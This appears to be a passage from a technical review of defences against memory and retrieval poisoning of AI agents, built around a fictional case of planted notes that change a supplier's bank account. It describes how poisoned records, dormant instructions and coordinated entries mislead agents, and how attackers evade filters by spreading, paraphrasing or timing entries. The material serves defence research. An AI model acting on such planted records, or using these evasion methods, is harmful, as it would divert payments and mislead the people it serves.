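All of these screens judge one entry at a time, so they can miss harm that appears only later. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, a benchmark that shares its name with a different paper, measured how much this matters. They checked 1,227 attack cases by hand and ran them on ten language models with three types of memory. The cases have three levels of difficulty:

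- **One harmful record.** A single note says that Alder's account now ends in 9020.
- **Several records that combine.** One note says that Alder has two accounts, another that Alder prefers the newer one, and a third that the newer one ends in 9020.
- **A dormant record.** A note has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as an instruction to copy an outside address into every month-end report.

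The table gives the ASR at each level, averaged over the models. Gao and colleagues call it the behavioural corruption rate.

| Defence | One record | Several records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check on each new record | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Trust-based sanitisation | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
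| Filter for unusual records | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Combination of write-time and retrieval-time checks | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Accuracy on unpoisoned tasks stayed close to 94% with every defence in the table. Gao and colleagues conclude that write-time checks have a structural blind spot for combined and dormant records. The consistency check fits this account, since it stopped 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded with one record, 56% of those with several and 64% of those with a dormant one. The language model fits it less well, because it stopped 75% of such dormant attacks, slightly more than the 73% for single records. An instruction to send reports to an outside address can look suspicious on the day it arrives, even if it takes effect a month later. Records that combine are harder for the model to catch, because each of the three notes about Alder could be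 true and harmless.

Gao and colleagues also traced where attacks failed when write-time defences were in place. The defences blocked 40% of single harmful records, while 26% got through and changed the agent's behaviour. Among dormant records, 47% changed its behaviour. In combined attacks, 39% failed because the agent stored the records but did not retrieve all of them together. When it did, they changed its behaviour 84% of the time.

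### Can a screen recognise a coordinated group?

Screens could examine groups of new entries instead of single ones. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, argue that this cannot work either. They start from an earlier defence that keeps a fixed set of test queries and rejects any new document that would rank highly for too many of them. Their argument has five premises:

1. A screen of this kind sees the vectors of newly arrived entries and the test queries. It does not see which questions users will ask later.
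2. An attacker can write ten entries that all match one question. Each ranks highly for too few test queries to look suspicious, but together they fill the top ten for that question.
3. The screen must therefore judge groups. A genuine upload on a narrow new topic is also a group of similar entries in an area that the test queries barely cover.
4. No test can separate attacks from genuine uploads better than the two differ statistically.
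5. The attacker can spread the entries out until that difference almost disappears.

It follows that the screen must either miss the attack or block genuine uploads. The fourth premise is a mathematical result:

detection rate − false-removal rate ≤ TV(A, B)

Here A is the distribution of attack groups and B is the distribution of genuine groups. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under A and B. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If TV is 0.03, a screen allowed to remove 1% of genuine groups can detect at most 4% of attacks.

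Experiments support the premise about filling the top ten. In a store of 100,000 documents, ten planted entries took almost all ten places, and a language model then repeated the false claim for 88% of the targeted questions. A check for clusters of near-identical entries caught the simplest version of the attack every time. When the attacker spread the entries more widely, they still held 4.5 of the ten places after two group checks were combined. Making the checks stricter did not help, even at a false-removal rate of 10%.

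The evidence that the difference disappears is weaker. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of groups, using every vector-based sign they could compute. It perfectly separated attacks from genuine uploads in their natural positions, including those on niche topics. It did no better than chance only when they had moved the genuine documents' vectors to positions like the attack's. With such documents in the mix, it detected 4.2% of attacks at a false-removal rate of 1%. It is unclear how often genuine uploads land in those positions. A better classifier might also succeed where this one failed, so the result cannot prove that TV is near zero.

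Pathak and Sharma's proof covers only screens that use the vectors of new entries and the test queries, although they claim at one point to have defeated every filter that acts before storage. The proof doesn't cover screens that check an entry's text or compare it with stored notes. For example, ten notes giving Alder's account as 9020 would conflict with the stored 4417, and a consistency check could detect this. Pathak and Sharma tried only one text-based check, a perplexity filter, which measures how predictable the wording is. It flagged none of their fluent entries.

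Group checks are even harder in large stores, which operators often split into shards that each hold some of the entries. If operators check each shard's arrivals separately, the attacker can spread the ten entries so that no shard receives more than one. These checks then find no group, but a search across the whole store still retrieves the entries together. A shared record of all arrivals restores the check, at least for tight clusters. Keeping that record consistent across shards takes time, during which the planted entries may already be in use.

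Pathak and Sharma address this problem with a second detector that uses retrieval data, which does not exist when an entry is written. It looks for recent entries that dominate the results for one query but that few other queries retrieve. It caught all the attacks on 300 target questions at a false-removal rate of 1%. They concede that an attacker could evade it by targeting popular questions, planting entries slowly or sending fake queries to simulate demand.

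### Storing evidence before belief

The screens described so far can only store an entry or reject it. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) proposes SAGE-Mem, a system that can also store an observation as evidence. SAGE-Mem promotes the observation to belief only if it has enough independent support and nothing conflicts with it. A further check at retrieval limits which stored entries the agent may use in its reasoning.

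Under such a rule, the email about account 9020 could enter the memory as evidence. Ten more notes drawn from the same email would add no independent support, and the conflict with 4417 would also prevent promotion. This partly answers Pathak and Sharma, because a group of similar entries no longer gains authority from its size. But it works only if the system can tell which sources are independent, and the attacker they describe can spread entries over several accounts.

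Pandey tested SAGE-Mem on long conversations containing text and images, with unsupported claims inserted. Pandey compared it with MMA, which defends only at retrieval, and with RSum.

| System | Attacks written to memory | Attacks retrieved | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 100% | 15.8% | 65.5% |
| RSum | 0.4% | 0.8% | 41.0% |
| SAGE-Mem | 0.4% | at most 0.2% | 41.8% |

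SAGE-Mem kept out nearly all the planted content, but the agent completed about a third fewer legitimate tasks with it than with MMA. The conference abstract of *Before It Persists* gives slightly different completion rates, 46.0% for SAGE-Mem and 64.2% for the comparison system. RSum did almost as well as SAGE-Mem on every measure, so this test gives little sign that SAGE-Mem's results come from separating evidence from belief.

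Web browsing was harder to defend. Across five types of attack, SAGE-Mem let 25.5% of attacks into memory, and 56.4% succeeded at retrieval. A stricter version for browsing, BrowseGuard-Extended, cut these figures to 3.7% and 36.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 19.8% to 9.5%. In a narrower test, attackers used web pages to try to overwrite a correct answer. The basic BrowseGuard blocked all 388 attempts and kept task completion at 15.5%, close to the 16.0% without an attack.

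The promotion rule also delays true information that has only one source. Alder's genuine email in March would remain evidence until an independent source confirmed it, and in the meantime the agent would have only the old account to pay.

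## What can be caught when an entry is retrieved?

A write-time screen has to assess the note about account 9020 before anyone asks about Alder. In June, when an employee wants to pay Alder, a query-time check can examine the note alongside the employee's question and the other entries the search returned. The search brings together planted notes even if they arrived weeks apart from different accounts. A query-time check can also run the language model with and without an entry and compare its answers to the question, which a write-time screen can't do because no one has asked the question yet.

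### Entries that are too much alike

Attackers often plant several passages for one question. Each must resemble the question and support the same false answer, so their vectors tend to lie close together. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among planted passages on MS MARCO, compared with 0.309 among legitimate ones. Their filter, RAGDefender, removes the closely grouped passages without calling a language model.

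RAGDefender first estimates how many of the retrieved entries are planted. For questions that a single passage can answer, it splits the entries into two clusters by similarity. It then picks the five most characteristic words in the retrieved set and counts the entries that contain at least three of them. If more than half of the entries do, it uses the size of the larger cluster as its estimate. Otherwise, it uses the size of the smaller one.

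If this estimate is N, RAGDefender lists the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of entries, which is as many pairs as N entries can form. It scores each entry by summing the squared similarities of the listed pairs that include it, then removes the N entries with the highest scores.

Suppose June's search returns three planted notes giving 9020, the true note from March, and the note about Alder's August closure. The clusters have three and two members, and only the three planted notes contain most of the characteristic words, so N = 3 and the list has three pairs. If each pair of planted notes has a similarity of 0.95, those pairs fill the list. Each planted note appears in two pairs and scores 2 × 0.95² = 1.8, while the legitimate notes score zero and stay.

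On Natural Questions, with 20 planted passages against five legitimate ones, the RAGDefender filter cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 89% to 2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the language model. Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. On MS MARCO, those who made their passages as dissimilar as they could reached an ASR of 97% without the filter and 15% with it. With the filter, attackers who used synonyms reached 12% and those who paraphrased reached 8%. The filter did much worse inside BlendedRAG, a system that mixes keyword and vector search, where the ASR on MS MARCO fell only from 87% to 78%.

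The main tests were easy in one respect, because the legitimate passages did not form a tight group. Only one of the five answered the question, and the other four were loosely related. Legitimate entries in an agent's memory would often be more alike. After Alder's real move, the agent might store a note about the email, a record of the first payment to 4417 and Alder's confirmation that the money arrived. All three concern one fact, share most of their words and match June's question. If the search returned them with two less related notes, RAGDefender would use the arithmetic above and remove all three true entries. It also cannot classify every entry as legitimate, because the smaller of two clusters always has at least one member.

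### Can a filter tell a conspiracy from agreement?

Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, treat this overlap as the central difficulty. Their filter, CoordGuard, weights the similarity of two entries i and j by how well the less relevant of them matches the question q:

W(i, j) = cos(i, j) × min(cos(q, i), cos(q, j))

Two notes about the August closure might have a similarity of 0.9 to each other but only 0.44 to the question, which gives a weight of 0.40. Two planted notes with a similarity of 0.9 to each other and to the question get 0.81. CoordGuard links the pairs whose weights stand out from the rest of the retrieved set, treats linked entries as a group, and scores each group:

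score = (average similarity within the group) × (average similarity to the question) × log(1 + group size)

A filter can score groups of retrieved notes by their similarities. An operator can set it to remove the highest-scoring group every time, or only when the score exceeds a threshold set on ordinary retrievals. Three true notes with the same similarities as three planted ones get the same score, so the filter can't tell them apart. Li and colleagues compared attacked questions with unattacked ones using seven encoders. The attacked question scored higher in 66% to 74% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

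The tests of CoordGuard used Natural Questions, with three planted passages per question, five retrieved passages and the model Qwen2.5-7B. They also included BiRD, a filter from *BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). BiRD uses each retrieved entry as a query and compares the resulting ranking with the question's. Planted entries tend to retrieve one another, so their rankings resemble the question's. The filter divides the entry's similarity to the question by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two rankings, and by default removes entries that score above 2.5. At a similarity of 0.9, an entry with ρ = 0.8 scores 4.5 and is removed, while one with ρ = 0.3 scores 1.3 and is kept.

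The ASR in this table counts only questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top five, which was 94% of them.

| Filter | Correct answers without an attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| CoordGuard, always removing a group | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| BiRD, strict threshold | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| CoordGuard, moderate threshold | 30.2% | 26.7% |
| BiRD, looser threshold | about 30% | 47.9% |
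| CoordGuard, looser threshold | 31.5% | 33.1% |

The two filters are about equal at their strictest, but CoordGuard stops far more attacks when the operator wants to keep most correct answers. Gao and colleagues' own tests of BiRD, with Natural Questions and the same language model, show a similar loss of correct answers. BiRD cut the attack success rate from 89% to 16%, but correct answers without an attack fell from 77% to 62%. When the attacker planted instructions instead of falsehoods, BiRD made almost no difference to the success rate (26% before, 25% after). Gao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about BiRD.

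When CoordGuard always removes a group, it deletes about half of the retrieved passages, including for 90% of unattacked questions. In 80% of the cases where this lost a correct answer, it had deleted every passage that supported the answer. The number of deletions does not explain its effect on attacks, since deleting the same number of passages at random left the attack success rate (ASR) at 47%. The loss of accuracy also depends on the dataset. On HotpotQA's multi-passage questions, the ASR fell from 73.5% to 30.9%, while accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

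Blocking the attacker's answer often fails to restore the correct one. Among questions where the attack had worked, CoordGuard restored the correct answer in 21% of cases, and in 61% the model gave a different wrong answer. For an agent that pays bills, using a different wrong account number would be nearly as harmful as using the attacker's.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of planted passages while keeping the question and the legitimate passages the same. With CoordGuard, the ASR was 7% with two planted passages and 8% with three, but 21% with one, because a single passage cannot form a group. *GuardRAG* (2026), which describes another cluster-based filter, reports the same two limits. The filter weakens when the search returns few planted documents, and it may remove legitimate documents that closely agree.

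Attackers who know about CoordGuard gain little against its strictest setting. Choosing among candidate texts to lower the group's score raised the ASR only from 18% to 22%, and writing texts to be less alike raised it to 29%. Thresholds that spare more ordinary retrievals are easier to evade. At a threshold that left 95% of ordinary retrievals alone, choosing among candidate texts cut the share of attacks that triggered the filter from 33% to 13%, and the ASR reached 50.5%. Li and colleagues leave open how well the filter would work against an attacker who optimises against the whole system at once.

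### Removing one entry and asking again

A lone planted entry may escape a search for groups, but it still has to change the answer. RAGuard's second layer measures that change by having the language model answer the question once with all k entries, then again with each entry left out in turn.

The first part of the score measures how much the answer changes when an entry is removed. It equals 1 − sᵢ, where sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the full answer and the answer without entry i, so it is zero when removing the entry changes nothing. It cannot distinguish planted entries from true ones, because removing the only true entry also changes the answer.

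Kumar and colleagues therefore add a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of the model's output, H = −Σ p log p, is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when several compete. They estimate it from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The change that entry i causes is

ΔHᵢ = H(all entries) − H(all entries except i).

This is positive when the model becomes more certain without the entry. A falsehood that contradicts the other entries should confuse the model, so removing it should lower the entropy. Removing a useful true entry should raise the entropy and make ΔHᵢ negative. The score counts negative values as zero, so that they cannot cancel out a changed answer:

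Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ · max(0, ΔHᵢ), with λ = 0.5.

The filter removes the entry with the highest score, and the model answers again from the rest. Suppose three entries come back for the question about Alder, and the model answers 9020 with an entropy of 0.9. With invented values for the other runs, the scores are:

| Entry left out | New answer | Similarity to full answer | New entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
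| Planted note (9020) | 4417 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70 |
| True note (4417) | 9020 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| August closure | 9020 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The planted note goes, and the model answers 4417.

With this layer switched on, no attack succeeded in any test on Natural Questions. Kumar and colleagues ran those tests at 10% and 30% poisoning, where 35 attacks had succeeded without it across the ordinary and the adversarially trained encoder. The smaller tests had only 69 relevant queries, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%.

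Kumar and colleagues exclude six classes of attack from this result: instructions hidden in documents, trigger phrases, texts tuned with knowledge of the model's parameters, floods of irrelevant documents, manipulated queries, and attempts to sway opinion on questions without a single right answer. AgentPoison uses a trigger phrase and the MemoryDojo attacks use hidden instructions, so the zero does not apply to two of the main threats to agents. The retrieved set also never held more than one planted passage.

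The formula can also lead the filter to remove a true entry. Suppose the model resists the attack and answers 4417 when it has all three entries, again with an entropy of 0.9. Leaving out the true note now changes the answer to 9020 and gives a score of 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. Leaving out the planted note changes only the entropy and gives a score of 0.30. The filter therefore removes the true note, and an attack that had failed now succeeds. The score identifies the entry the current answer depends on, whether or not that entry is true. Kumar and colleagues list a related failure, in which a legitimate passage with a unique fact dominates the answer and the filter removes it. Their tests may rarely have included both a true passage and a planted one that conflicted with it, since the retriever usually missed the true passage.

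They also warn that two answers can differ in one detail, such as a date that is off by a year, and still have very similar vectors. Two sentences that differ only in an account number are such a case, so the 0.60 in the table may overstate how well the filter works.

### When planted entries support each other

If a second planted note also gives 9020, the model might answer 9020 with an entropy of 0.7. Leaving out either planted note doesn't change the answer, because the other still produces it. The entropy rises, say to 0.9, because the true note now conflicts with one note instead of two. Both planted notes score zero. Leaving out the true note also keeps the answer at 9020, but the entropy falls, say to 0.1, because the remaining notes agree. The true note scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, the highest of all.

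The numbers in this example are invented, not measured. Kumar and colleagues accept its first half and call coordinated entries the central known weakness of their filter. They have released code for a test with two to four such entries, but no results. They also propose repeating the procedure after each removal, arguing that once the first planted entry is gone, the influence of the others shows, but in this example the procedure would remove the true note first.

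Research on tracing a model's output back to its sources supports the argument. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, note that a text's leave-one-out score can be very small when another text alone would produce the same output. The Shapley value is a better measure. It averages the effect of adding a text to many subsets of the others. One such subset holds only the true note, and adding a planted note to it may well change the answer. TracLLM averages only the largest of these effects and tests texts in groups to save model calls. It identified 89% of the malicious texts that the PoisonedRAG attack had planted on Natural Questions.

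Wang and colleagues designed their method for investigations after an attack, when someone already knows the output was wrong. A true note contributes to a correct answer in the same way a planted note does to a false one, so a filter that runs on every question would still need other evidence that the answer might be wrong.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Leave-one-out testing calls the model six times when five entries are retrieved, and asking a model to judge every retrieved entry also takes a lot of computation. A cascade runs a lighter check first and uses the heavier one only when the first is inconclusive.

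*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) first checks only the metadata of the retrieved entries. Its detector computes three numbers for the set: the share of pairs written close together in time, one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries, and the largest share of entries from the same session. In the paper's worked example, three of four entries come from one writer, seconds apart, in one session, so the numbers are 3/6 = 0.50, 1 − 2/4 = 0.50 and 3/4 = 0.75. A weighted combination of these gives a score of 0.91, and the detector flags the set because the score is above the threshold of 0.78. About 95% of clean sets score below that threshold.

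If the score is lower, a language model judge estimates the probability that each entry is malicious and flags the set of entries if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold. Deshmukh and colleagues set this threshold using conformal prediction. They run the judge on N clean sets and choose a threshold that few of them exceed. As long as later clean sets come from the same distribution, the judge will wrongly flag at most a fraction 0.05 + 1/(N + 1) of them, which is 8.2% for N = 30.

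The MemShield tests covered 48 combinations of language model, retriever and dataset, with datasets including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They measured the share of poisoned sets flagged, not the attack success rate (ASR). The judge alone flagged 38% on average and the cascade 99%. With Mistral-7B, the judge gave even clean entries such high estimates that the threshold rose to the maximum and the judge flagged nothing. The metadata detector alone also reached 99%, so the judge added almost nothing to detection in these tests.

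False alarms averaged 9.6%, although Deshmukh and Das state in their conference abstract that the rate stayed within the 8.2% bound. That bound covers only the judge, and the metadata detector can add about 5% of its own. The reported saving of 67.8% in judge calls was largely because two thirds of the retrieved sets in the test were poisoned and the first check caught nearly all of them. An agent with a mostly clean memory would send most of its retrievals on to the judge.

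Attackers can change metadata more easily than meaning. Detection fell to 87% when they spread the entries over time, to 73% when they rotated writers, and to 47% when they avoided all three signs. MemShield is not designed to catch single planted entries. It may also mistake an agent's ordinary work for an attack, since three true notes that the agent wrote about Alder on one March afternoon would share a writer, a time and a session.

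Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, put the text through three checks:

1. A second encoder sorts the retrieved entries into three clusters, and TRIS keeps only the largest.
2. TRIS drops any entry whose first 20 tokens largely repeat the question.
3. A language model answers the question from its own knowledge and drops entries that strongly contradict that answer. By default, this check runs only when the other two disagree.

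TRIS keeps the largest cluster, whereas RAGDefender and CoordGuard often delete it. This works because the attacker planted at most five of the 50 entries that TRIS retrieves. With GPT-3.5-turbo and 100 questions per dataset, the ASR fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. When TRIS retrieved only five entries, the ASR was between 85% and 93%. With ten or more, it was 3% to 4%, so an agent that normally reads five entries would have to retrieve more and filter them first.

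Munir and colleagues also ran the checks separately on Natural Questions. The middle column shows the ASR for planted texts that repeat the question, and the right-hand column shows it for texts tuned with knowledge of the encoder.

| Checks in use | Question repeated | Tuned to the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clusters | 33% | 57% |
| Repeated question | 4% | about 71% |
| Model's knowledge | 68% | about 71% |
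| Clusters and repeated question | 3% | 53% |
| Clusters and model's knowledge | 11% | 28% |
| All three, always on | 9% | 28% |

The check for a repeated question provides nearly all the protection against the simpler attack. Always running the third check makes results against this attack worse, because the model sometimes discards legitimate passages that differ from its own knowledge. Only the combination of clusters and the model's knowledge helps much against tuned texts.

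An attacker who knows about TRIS can paraphrase the question instead of repeating it. This hardly affects the ranking, but it makes the second check almost useless. Against this attack, the ASR on Natural Questions was 45% without a defence, 32% with the first two checks and 15% with all three. Adding the third check also raised the share of correct answers under attack from 43% to 61%. Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who also know the second encoder or the exact thresholds.

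The third check depends on what the model learned in training. Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events after that training, and the check abstained on all ten, leaving every entry in place. It would presumably abstain on Alder's account too. Clustering would then be the only remaining check against an attacker who paraphrased the question.

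## When does a vote among retrieved entries protect the answer?

A vote among retrieved entries can protect the answer without identifying the planted entry, which a filter must do before it can remove it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called isolate-then-aggregate and a system named RobustRAG. The language model answers the question once from each retrieved entry, without seeing the others, and a fixed rule combines the answers, so one planted entry corrupts one vote. If several models instead vote on one shared context, the same entry can mislead them all.

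### A vote with five entries

Suppose June's search returns five entries about Alder's account. Each planted entry replaces an honest one and gives 9020. In the middle column, every honest entry gives 4417. In the right-hand column, one honest entry is an old payment record with Alder's previous account, which ended in 3308.

| Planted entries | All honest entries give 4417 | One honest entry gives 3308 |
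|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 votes to 1, safe | 3 for 4417, 1 for 3308, 1 planted: safe |
| 2 | 3 votes to 2, safe | 2 for 4417, 1 for 3308, 2 planted: not safe |
| 3 | 2 votes to 3, attacker wins | 1 for 4417, 1 for 3308, 3 planted: attacker wins |

With two planted entries and one outdated one, 9020 ties with 4417. The attacker could also make both planted entries say 3308, which would then win by three votes to two. The result is safe only if, among the honest votes,

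votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > number of planted entries.

When this holds, the defender has a certified guarantee that nothing the attacker writes in that number of entries can change the winner, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The guarantee assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same text, and that no more than the stated number of planted entries reach the top-k. RobustRAG does not enforce that limit. Xiang and colleagues consider it realistic for web search, where pushing many pages into the top ten is hard. It may not hold for an agent's memory, because someone who can get one email into it can often send six.

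### From votes to free text

Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly no matter what one planted passage out of ten contains. On multiple-choice questions about recent news from the RealtimeQA dataset, Mistral-7B answered 81% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 71%.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "4417" and "the account ending in 4417" are different strings. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and has the model answer again using only the frequent keywords. On the same news questions in free-text form, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, but certified accuracy was only 38%. On Natural Questions, it answered 61% correctly without an attack, and certified accuracy was 26%.

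Actual attacks did less damage than these bounds allow. PoisonedRAG's attack success rate on the news questions fell from 80% to 15%, and the model still answered 72% correctly. The certified figure is much lower because it covers the worst text anyone could write.

Isolation also fails on questions that need two entries. If one entry is an instruction to use the account on Alder's latest invoice and another contains the invoice, neither gives the answer alone. RobustRAG can put several entries in each group, but this leaves fewer votes. In one test, groups of three removed a seven-point loss of ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

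### Keeping the largest set that agrees

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose documents. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the language model reads that set together. This recovers much of the detail that keyword counting loses.

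Suppose five entries, numbered by rank, give two answers: entries 1, 2 and 3 give 4417, and entries 4 and 5 give 9020. If the checker catches every contradiction, the largest set is {1, 2, 3}. If it misses that entry 5 contradicts entries 1 and 2, the set {1, 2, 5} is equally large. ReliabilityRAG then chooses {1, 2, 3} because entry 3 ranks above entry 5.

If the checker is perfect and fewer than half the documents are planted, the chosen set contains all the honest documents and no planted ones. This is because the honest documents all agree, and any set with a planted document must exclude every honest one, which makes it smaller. For a checker that makes mistakes, the proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are planted and that errors are infrequent and independent. In simulations with ten documents, planted ones rarely entered the largest set unless there were more than about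 three, even when the checker missed 20% to 40% of the contradictions between honest and planted answers.

The next table shows results with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, one of which carried a hidden instruction. Another language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100. Each cell lists results without an attack, with the planted document ranked first, and with it ranked tenth.

| Method | Natural Questions, correct answers | Biographies, score |
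|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67% / 31% / 41% | 81 / 66 / 10 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60% / 58% / 59% | 61 / 60 / 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66% / 60% / 65% | 80 / 78 / 79 |

For larger retrieved sets, ReliabilityRAG weights each document by reliability and draws small random samples that favour documents with higher weights. The model answers from each sample, and the contradiction check runs on those answers. If planted documents make up a share η of the total weight, a sample of m documents contains none of them with probability (1 − η)^m. For η = 0.1 and m = 2, this is 0.81, and the probability that at least half of 20 samples contain no planted documents is guaranteed to be above 97%.

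In the tests with 50 documents, each document had 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it. A planted document in first place therefore held about 10% of the weight, and one in last place about 0.06%. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the news questions fell from 72% without an attack to 54% with the planted document in first place, but stayed at 72% with it in last place.

These weights make sense for a search engine, whose ranking partly reflects how trustworthy a site is. An agent's memory usually ranks entries by similarity to the query, and the planted note about Alder came first in that ranking. Weighting votes by rank would therefore give the attacker's note the most influence. An agent would need to base the weights on something else, such as the source of each entry.

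The assumption that honest entries agree is also less likely to hold in memory. For example, three old payment records give account 3308, while the March note gives 4417. The outdated records form the largest consistent set, so the agent pays the wrong account even without an attack.

### A bound on vectors instead of answers

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) selects a group of passages without generating separate answers. The system retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 groups of three, and represents each group by joining its passages' vectors. It picks the group at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the groups. The language model then receives a weighted average of that group's three vectors.

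The bound holds only when more than half of the groups contain no planted passages. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are, so the bound no longer applies.

On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 46% to 1%, compared with 9% for RobustRAG in the same test. However, the bound limits how far the combined vector can move and does not directly constrain the answer. The average limit in that test was 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees), which corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.33, so the bound would permit a large change in meaning. Even a tight bound might not protect an account number, since two notes that differ in four digits have very similar vectors.

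### Comparing lines of reasoning

The systems above were built for document search. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies consensus to an agent's memory of past tasks. For each retrieved entry, the model writes out how that entry bears on the current request. A-MemGuard reduces this explanation to a reasoning path, a chain of things and the relations between them, and discards entries whose paths differ too much from the rest.

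Suppose three past tasks lead to the path "new account → phone the supplier → pay" and a planted one leads to "new account → pay at once". The planted path stands out, although paying a supplier is harmless in itself. A-MemGuard stores the rejected path as a lesson in a separate memory. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if it finds a close match. This is meant to keep the agent from using one mistake as a precedent for the next.

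*A-MemGuard* claims that its system cuts attack success rates by over 95%, and its ICML 2026 version repeats this headline claim, but the detailed results are more mixed. The ranges below cover different language models and, in the first three rows, different retrievers.

| Attack and measure | No defence | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison on health records, success at retrieval | 100% | 0–2% |
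| AgentPoison on health records, success on the final task | 100% | 6–36% |
| AgentPoison on general questions, success on the final task | 28–54% | 18–43% |
| MINJA-style attack on exam questions | 66–67% | 23–26% |

Only the first row consistently supports the claim. Retrieving more entries strengthened the consensus. In one health-record setting, the attack's final success rate fell from 42% with two entries to 4% with eight.

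Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the official A-MemGuard checker, running on GPT-5.4-mini, with a health-record agent that retrieved four entries per query. The test used nine pairs of patients, with 103 queries per pair, and counted an entry each time it was retrieved. Against the paper's own attack, the checker flagged 75.6% of the appearances of planted entries and 44.9% of those of honest entries. Against MINJA, the figures were 67.9% for planted entries and 43.4% for honest ones. If the checker flagged entries independently at the 44.9% rate, an agent that retrieved four honest entries would keep all four only about 9% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the false positives rule out A-MemGuard as a standalone defence in this setting. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) reports a much smaller test in which A-MemGuard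 detected 7 of 14 planted entries and blocked 8 of 10 honest ones.

One difficulty with voting is that planted entries can become the majority. For one of the patient pairs in the MAFIA tests, at least three of the four retrieved entries were planted for 60 of the 103 queries, so any honest entry was outnumbered. The checker could still flag planted entries in those cases because it also looks for unsafe reasoning. Karamchandani and colleagues raise the same objection to voting in discussing FARMA, which adds consistent forged records until they form the consensus.

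Another objection is that comparing paths amounts to an ordinary vote when memories hold facts instead of past tasks. If the true note gives the path "Alder → has account → 4417" and the planted one gives "Alder → has account → 9020", the paths differ only in the number, so the vote is on the number. Wei and colleagues found that relations drawn from harmful and harmless records overlapped by less than 1% on average, but that evidence comes from records of agents' behaviour, where an attack changes what the agent does. If the search returns only one note about the account, there is nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), which tests an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the consensus check for single records for this reason.

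### Signatures, random samples and a vote on meaning

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) combines a vote with a check on where entries came from. When the agent writes an entry, a server adds a signature computed from the text, the session, the time and a secret key. At retrieval, the system ignores entries without a valid signature. In tests on 15 questions about a fictional company's policies, the signature check cut the attack success rate from 93–100% to zero for attackers who wrote directly to the database.

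A signature shows that an entry came through the normal route, not that it is true. If the agent reads a false email about Alder and saves a note about it, the server signs the note. With signatures as the only defence, attacks through this route still succeeded 93–100% of the time.

SMSR therefore retrieves up to 20 signed entries and draws five at random. The model answers from those five, and the system repeats the draw until it has five answers. With t planted entries among m candidates, a sample of k contains none of them with probability

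C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. The attacker needs at least three of the five samples to contain a planted entry. Sharma's bound assumes the worst case, in which every such sample produces the attacker's answer.

| Planted entries among 20 | Samples containing one | Highest possible ASR | Candidates needed for a bound of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
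| 1 | 25% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% | 57 |

With one planted entry among about 20, the measured attack success rate was 8.0% over 450 trials. With only 11 candidates, the bound rises to 41.5%, and the measured rate was 37.8%. In a test where the agent itself wrote the planted entry after an ordinary conversation, the attack success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

How the system counts the answers matters as much as the sampling. If it counts exact strings, an attacker can win with a minority of the samples, because honest answers vary in wording while a specific falsehood tends to come out the same each time. Suppose two of five samples contain the planted note, and both produce the answer "The account ends in 9020". The other three contain nothing about the account and produce "I have no record of it", "No account is on file" and "I couldn't find Alder's details".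 The false answer wins with two votes, since each of the others gets only one.

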